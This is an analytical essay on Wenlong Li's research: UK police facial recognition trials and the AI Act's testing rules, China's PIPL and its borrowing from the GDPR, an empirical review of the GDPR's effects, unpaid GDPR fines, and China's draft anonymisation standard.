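In Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*, a Met spokesperson acknowledged that the early testing "was limited" and said the force had commissioned independent tests for this reason. The Met considers its use of the technology lawful and proportionate, and said it had led to more than 1,300 arrests since the start of 2024. South Wales Police replied that the National Physical Laboratory had tested the software independently.

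The Met has since reported far fewer mistakes, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. But the arrest rate in 2025 was about one per 3,500 faces, much the same as at Romford in February 2019. The Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, the South East Londoner reported.

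The software's settings may explain some of the improvement. Police can set the threshold for how similar two faces must be before the software raises an alert. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NeoFace for the Met at several thresholds. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the default of 0.6 implied about one false alert per 6,000 faces, while 0.64 produced none in the test. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly flagged black people more often than others.

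A stricter threshold also lets more wanted people pass unnoticed, and their number can't be worked out from counts of arrests and false alerts. Yeung and Li say that the 2023 test did not evaluate such misses. They seem to be wrong, because the laboratory reported true positive rates, and the miss rate is 100% minus the true positive rate.

Possible racial bias is still a concern. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The force called the sample very small and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in twenty; if two in five were, about one time in eighty. Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its use of the technology over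 concerns about racial bias.

The trials continue. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and made more than 170 arrests. The Met said in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. The arrests are a real result, but crime can fall for many reasons, and the Met would need to compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. A British Transport Police trial at London stations scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

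### The law on future trials

In 2026 the Met won a court case over its current facial recognition policy. The judges held that the policy gave an "adequate indication" of when the force would use the technology and did not find the argument about racial discrimination convincing, Sky News reported. The ruling doesn't settle whether the trials of 2016 to 2019 were lawful, because the Met ran them under earlier rules.

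Thirteen British forces were using live facial recognition by the end of 2025, and the home secretary plans to increase camera vans from 10 to 50. The government has also promised a legal framework and a single regulator in a Police Reform Bill, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Yeung and Li had seen little political willingness in the UK to impose significant restrictions. They may prove partly wrong, depending on how tightly the bill limits watchlists and whether it covers trials.

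In the EU, Article 60 of the AI Act sets rules for testing most kinds of high-risk AI in real-world conditions before it goes on sale. The developer needs a supervisory authority to approve its testing plan, and the European Commission has to specify what such a plan must contain. The Commission had not done so when Yeung and Li wrote their article, and they proposed that it base the requirements on the three responsibilities they set out.

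Article 60 already rules out some of what happened in London. It normally requires informed consent. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not negatively affect the people involved, as an arrest plainly would, and the organisers must delete their data afterwards. A trial like Berlin's, with properly informed volunteers, would be much easier to approve.

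The article may not apply, however, when a police force tests a product that is already on the market, as the Met did with NeoFace. It also doesn't require the developer to show that the system has any practical benefit, which Yeung and Li consider a significant omission.

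## Research on Chinese data law and the effects of the GDPR

China's PIPL resembles the GDPR in many places. In *From Brussels effect to gravity assists* (2024), Li and Jiahong Chen, a legal scholar at the University of Sheffield, asked why China would borrow so much from the EU, which is not a political ally and has a very different idea of rights. They argue that China used the GDPR to build a law quickly and will apply that law for its own purposes.

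### Why the Brussels Effect fits China poorly

The usual explanation for laws that resemble the GDPR is the Brussels Effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market forces. In what she calls the de facto effect, a firm that sells in Europe applies EU rules everywhere, even where the law does not require it, because one system is cheaper to run than two. In the de jure effect, another country changes its law, often because firms that already follow EU rules want their competitors at home to do the same. A country may also change its law because it wants personal data to flow freely from the EU or regards the GDPR as the gold standard.

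Li and Chen find little sign that China passed its Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) to secure data flows from the EU, to protect trade or in response to lobbying. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. But the EU's highest court looks closely at government access to data, and has twice struck down such decisions for the United States. Given the scale of Chinese surveillance, Li and Chen consider it unrealistic to think that China passed the PIPL to win such a decision. China also had little trade to protect. In 2021 the EU had a surplus of €2.7 million with China in information services, compared with a deficit of €563.6 million with the United States. Lobbying is an unlikely cause too, because Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market and the state kept Chinese technology companies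 under tight control.

The article's case against the gold-standard explanation is less persuasive. It calls the explanation especially weak for China, which insists on its sovereignty in cyberspace, but later says that the EU model prevailed "primarily for its ideational power or regulatory capacity". That is close to Bradford's view. Bradford had also doubted, before the PIPL existed, that EU rules on paper would mean much in a country that uses data for social control. The article and Bradford therefore disagree less than it first appears.

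Li and Chen also thought that Chinese companies were not high on the EU's enforcement agenda, apart from some action against TikTok. An Irish inquiry into TikTok's data transfers was still pending when they wrote, and in May 2025 the Irish regulator fined the company €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China. The fine came too late to explain a law passed in 2021, but it gives at least one large Chinese company a strong reason to care about EU rules. (Li was working for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, when the article came out in June 2024, though it lists him at Edinburgh.)

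### Gravity assist

In a gravity assist, a spacecraft flies close to a planet and uses its gravity to gain speed or change course on its way to another destination. Li and Chen use this as a metaphor for lawmaking, in which a country approaches a powerful foreign law, gains momentum from it, and then goes its own way.

Their account starts with "sources of gravity", their term for the Chinese laws that influenced the PIPL before the GDPR did. From 1988 to 2009, Chinese civil law protected privacy only if a person could show damage to their reputation. China then made selling personal information a crime in serious cases, added consent rules to consumer law, and passed a Cybersecurity Law in 2016, when many expected a data protection law. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, recognises personal information as a legally protected interest, but lawmakers declined to call it a right.

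The next stage is "strategic acceleration", the borrowing itself. The best evidence for it is that the PIPL applies to organisations abroad that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour, which is almost exactly the GDPR's test. The EU first proposed its version in 2012. Li and Chen found no similar wording in Chinese legislation before the PIPL draft of 2020, so coincidence is unlikely. The general principles are weaker evidence, because many of them go back to international agreements of 1980 and 1981.

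The GDPR requires independent supervisory authorities, while the PIPL's lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also an office of the Communist Party. Under the PIPL, a company generally needs a security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract under that regulator's rules to send data abroad. A person's consent can't replace these, although the GDPR accepts consent in some situations.

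Li and Chen call the last stage "asteroid capture". They expect China's policy of cyber sovereignty, the idea that a state should control its own digital infrastructure and information flows, to pull the PIPL into a permanent orbit. The EU's influence would then prove temporary.

### A rule on keeping data

The PIPL's limit on storage is borrowed from the GDPR but has different exceptions. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, though it may keep the data longer for public archives, research or statistics, with safeguards. Article 19 of the PIPL also limits storage to the shortest time necessary, except where a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

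A taxi app, for example, may keep a record of each trip to bill the passenger and handle complaints. Under either law, the app should delete or anonymize the record once it no longer needs it. But the Chinese government could issue a regulation requiring taxi apps to keep all trip records for ten years, and Article 19 doesn't limit its reasons for doing so. Li and Chen see this as a deliberate technique, in which China copied the principle but left vague what the GDPR spells out.

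The wording explains only part of the contrast. European governments can also order companies to keep data, but such an order has to be necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls and internet use. A Chinese passenger has no comparable court to turn to, and would probably be little better off if China had copied Article 5 word for word.

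### What the theory predicts

A simpler account is that China took the foreign rules it found useful and left the rest. This explains most of what Li and Chen describe. Their history of earlier Chinese laws is valuable, but anyone who studies legal borrowing would expect a country's existing laws to affect what it borrows.

The word "strategic" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Li and Chen acknowledge that public access to China's legislative documents is restricted, so they infer the lawmakers' intentions largely from the text. They also describe how legal scholars drafted several early bills, including one from 2005 that followed the EU's older data protection directive in some respects. Perhaps some European rules entered Chinese law because the professors who wrote the drafts knew them well.

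The comparison to asteroid capture adds Li and Chen's prediction that China will move away from the GDPR. A country that had merely borrowed from the GDPR might instead keep the borrowed rules or move closer to the original.

The early evidence for Li and Chen's prediction is mixed. In March 2024 China relaxed its controls on sending data abroad, which looks like a step towards the EU. Li and Chen argue that the change serves China's diplomacy and economic recovery, and so is another case of selective alignment. They may be right about the motive, but if both stricter and looser rules count as support for the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. They also say that the meaning of cyber sovereignty is "constantly evolving", which makes the prediction even harder to test.

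Chinese law has, however, moved closer to the EU's on data portability, the subject of Li's doctoral thesis, since Li and Chen wrote. The PIPL lets people move their data to another company under conditions that it left the regulator to set. China's regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, set conditions much like those in Article 20 of the GDPR.

Enforcement fits their account better. They expected Chinese authorities to favour state action against companies over helping individuals use their rights. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, lists three priorities for 2026: transfers abroad, data collection by mobile apps and the third-party code inside them, and security incidents. None of these concerns individuals' requests for access or deletion. But inspectors were already checking apps in this way in 2024, so existing practice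 mostly had to continue for the forecast to be right.

Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz used the term "Beijing Effect" in a 2021 article about how China shapes data governance in other countries, partly by supplying their digital infrastructure. According to Li and Chen, Bradford's later work also finds that China exerts influence more through infrastructure than through privacy standards. The Beijing Effect and Li and Chen's theory of gravity assist could both be true, since gravity assist explains what China adopts from abroad. Li and Chen suggest that their theory may apply to other countries in the Global South, but they test it only on China.

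### What 125 studies found about the GDPR

If China copied the GDPR partly for its reputation, it matters whether the GDPR works. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), Wenlong Li, Zihao Li, Wenkai Li, Yueming Zhang and Aolan Li collected research on EU data protection law published from 1995 to March 2022. They started from the view that legal scholars often argue about the GDPR but seldom look at evidence of its effects.

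The team searched seven academic databases for papers that contained "empirical" and either "GDPR" or "data protection", and checked the top 100 results on Google Scholar. At least two researchers screened each of the 380 papers this produced, with a third to settle disagreements, and 93 passed. The team found another 77 by following citations. It then excluded 41 papers as ineligible after reading them in full, and four more because it could not obtain them, which left 125.

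The 77 additions suggest that the search may have missed other relevant studies. Many such studies aren't labelled empirical, so the keywords missed them, and following citations tends to turn up work that other researchers already know. The review also excluded work not in English and reports that weren't peer reviewed, such as those by campaign groups.

Some of the clearest results concern consent. Degeling and colleagues studied 6,579 popular websites across the EU and found that 62.1% showed a consent notice after the GDPR took effect, 16% more than in January 2018. Nouwens and colleagues studied consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Matte and colleagues found 141 websites that recorded consent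 before the visitor had made any choice.

People who try to use their rights have mixed success. Dexe and colleagues asked seven Swedish insurers, which together covered at least 90% of the home insurance market, how they set premiums. Three did not explain even the basics. Other researchers showed that an impostor could use the right of access to obtain someone else's data. Companies have responded by asking for more proof of identity, which makes the right harder for everyone to use. Wong and Henderson met the same problem in their portability requests.

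The GDPR also affected competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors after it took effect, while concentration among vendors rose by 17%, to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Using data from Adobe, the same researchers found that page views and online sales fell by 12%. Some of that fall may come from visitors who refused tracking and so disappeared from the data. Interviews with smaller firms suggest that they found compliance harder than large firms did.

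Li and colleagues found almost no attempts to measure whether the GDPR achieves its main aims, and they considered many of the studies weak. Researchers mostly used surveys or material they could collect from websites, so they know much more about privacy policies and cookie banners than about what companies do with data internally. The right of access received more attention than all the other individual rights combined, while several parts of the law received none.

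They conclude that "success" and "failure" are poor labels for a law with 99 articles and several purposes, and that people judge it too much by its effect on the largest technology companies. The first point follows from the evidence, but the second is more a view about what the law is for, because the GDPR's supporters did expect it to change how those companies behave.

The review, *Mapping the Empirical Literature of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, appeared in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2025. The April 2025 version regroups the evidence under awareness and trust, operational performance, ripple effects and clarity, but its literature search still ends in March 2022. The authors also applied the review's lessons to research on data protection in China in a 2024 Chinese-language article, which is listed on Dr Zihao Li's University of Glasgow staff page.

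### Fines that nobody has collected

The review had criticised commentators for judging the GDPR by the number and size of its fines. Li and Zhang then began to follow what happens to fines after they are announced. *GDPR enforcement trends for companies in all sectors* (Li and Zhang, 2025) opened a series for the newsletter publisher Privacy Laws & Business. It covered decisions from 25 July to 24 August 2025 and tracked fine reductions, exemptions and collection, as well as orders to correct unlawful practices.

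In *Does the EU GDPR really bite?*, Li and Zhang argue that the law looks less formidable when judged by the fines authorities actually collect. The largest fines remain unpaid while technology companies fight them in court, which in their view threatens the law's power to deter. The article appeared in issue 200 of Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report*, dated 1 April 2026.

Irish figures from other sources show how large the gap can be. Ireland handles many of the biggest cases because Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters there. SayMine's *Ireland's DPC is owed more than €4 billion in fines*, a company blog post based on press reports, says that the Irish regulator imposed €4.04 billion over six years and had yet to collect €4.02 billion, which would mean it had collected about 0.5%. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) reports that the privacy group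 noyb puts the share at 0.6%.

PPC Land reports that 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines across the EU, or about €2.8 billion, has been annulled or is under challenge, which is less than the amount outstanding in Ireland alone. The two counts may use different dates or definitions, or some Irish fines may be unpaid without being under appeal.

Fines that haven't been collected may still be paid. The Irish regulator says it generally can't collect a fine until appeals have ended and a court has confirmed the penalty. Delay gives the company a limited benefit. A company that holds on to €1 billion for five years at 3% interest earns about €160 million, so it still has a strong reason to avoid the fine if it expects to lose. Deterrence depends much more on how often courts annul or reduce fines. The orders that Li and Zhang also track may matter more to a company than the money if they force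 it to change a profitable practice.

### China's anonymisation standard

Since moving to Zhejiang, Li has continued to write about Europe, including an article on the politics of data transfers for the privacy association IAPP, *Authorities to the left, German courts to the right*. His work on Chinese rules has become more practical. According to Internet Policy Review, he contributes to a working group on national standards for anonymisation methods.

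Anonymisation means altering personal data so that the people it describes can no longer be identified. The PIPL does not apply to anonymised information, so a company that anonymises its customer records can keep, share or sell them without following the law's rules on consent and storage.

In August 2025 China opened a draft standard on anonymisation for public comment. It sets two conditions, which follow the PIPL's definition. The data must no longer identify a particular person (de-identification), and it must be impossible to restore them to a form that does (irreversibility). A hospital that replaces patients' names with codes does not meet the second condition if it keeps a list matching codes to names. Destroying the list may not be enough either. If the records still show a date of birth, a postcode and a day of admission, somebody with another database might work out who a patient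 is.

Irreversibility is difficult to certify because it depends on what other data exists and what people may do with it later. If regulators read the condition literally, very little detailed data would count as anonymous, but a loose reading would let companies escape the PIPL by deleting a few columns. The GDPR's test is whether anyone is "reasonably likely" to identify the person, which allows for cost and effort. Li and Chen note that some Chinese scholars also want the boundary to depend on risk. The Guangzhou Internet Court took a similar approach when it held that a number identifying a vehicle was not personal information, partly because the number would be difficult to combine with other data.

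A draft standard has no legal force, so until China issues a final version, companies have to rely on the PIPL's short definition. The working group's standards were still in development when Internet Policy Review published Li's profile. The profile doesn't link him to any particular clause, so the draft can't be taken as a statement of his views.
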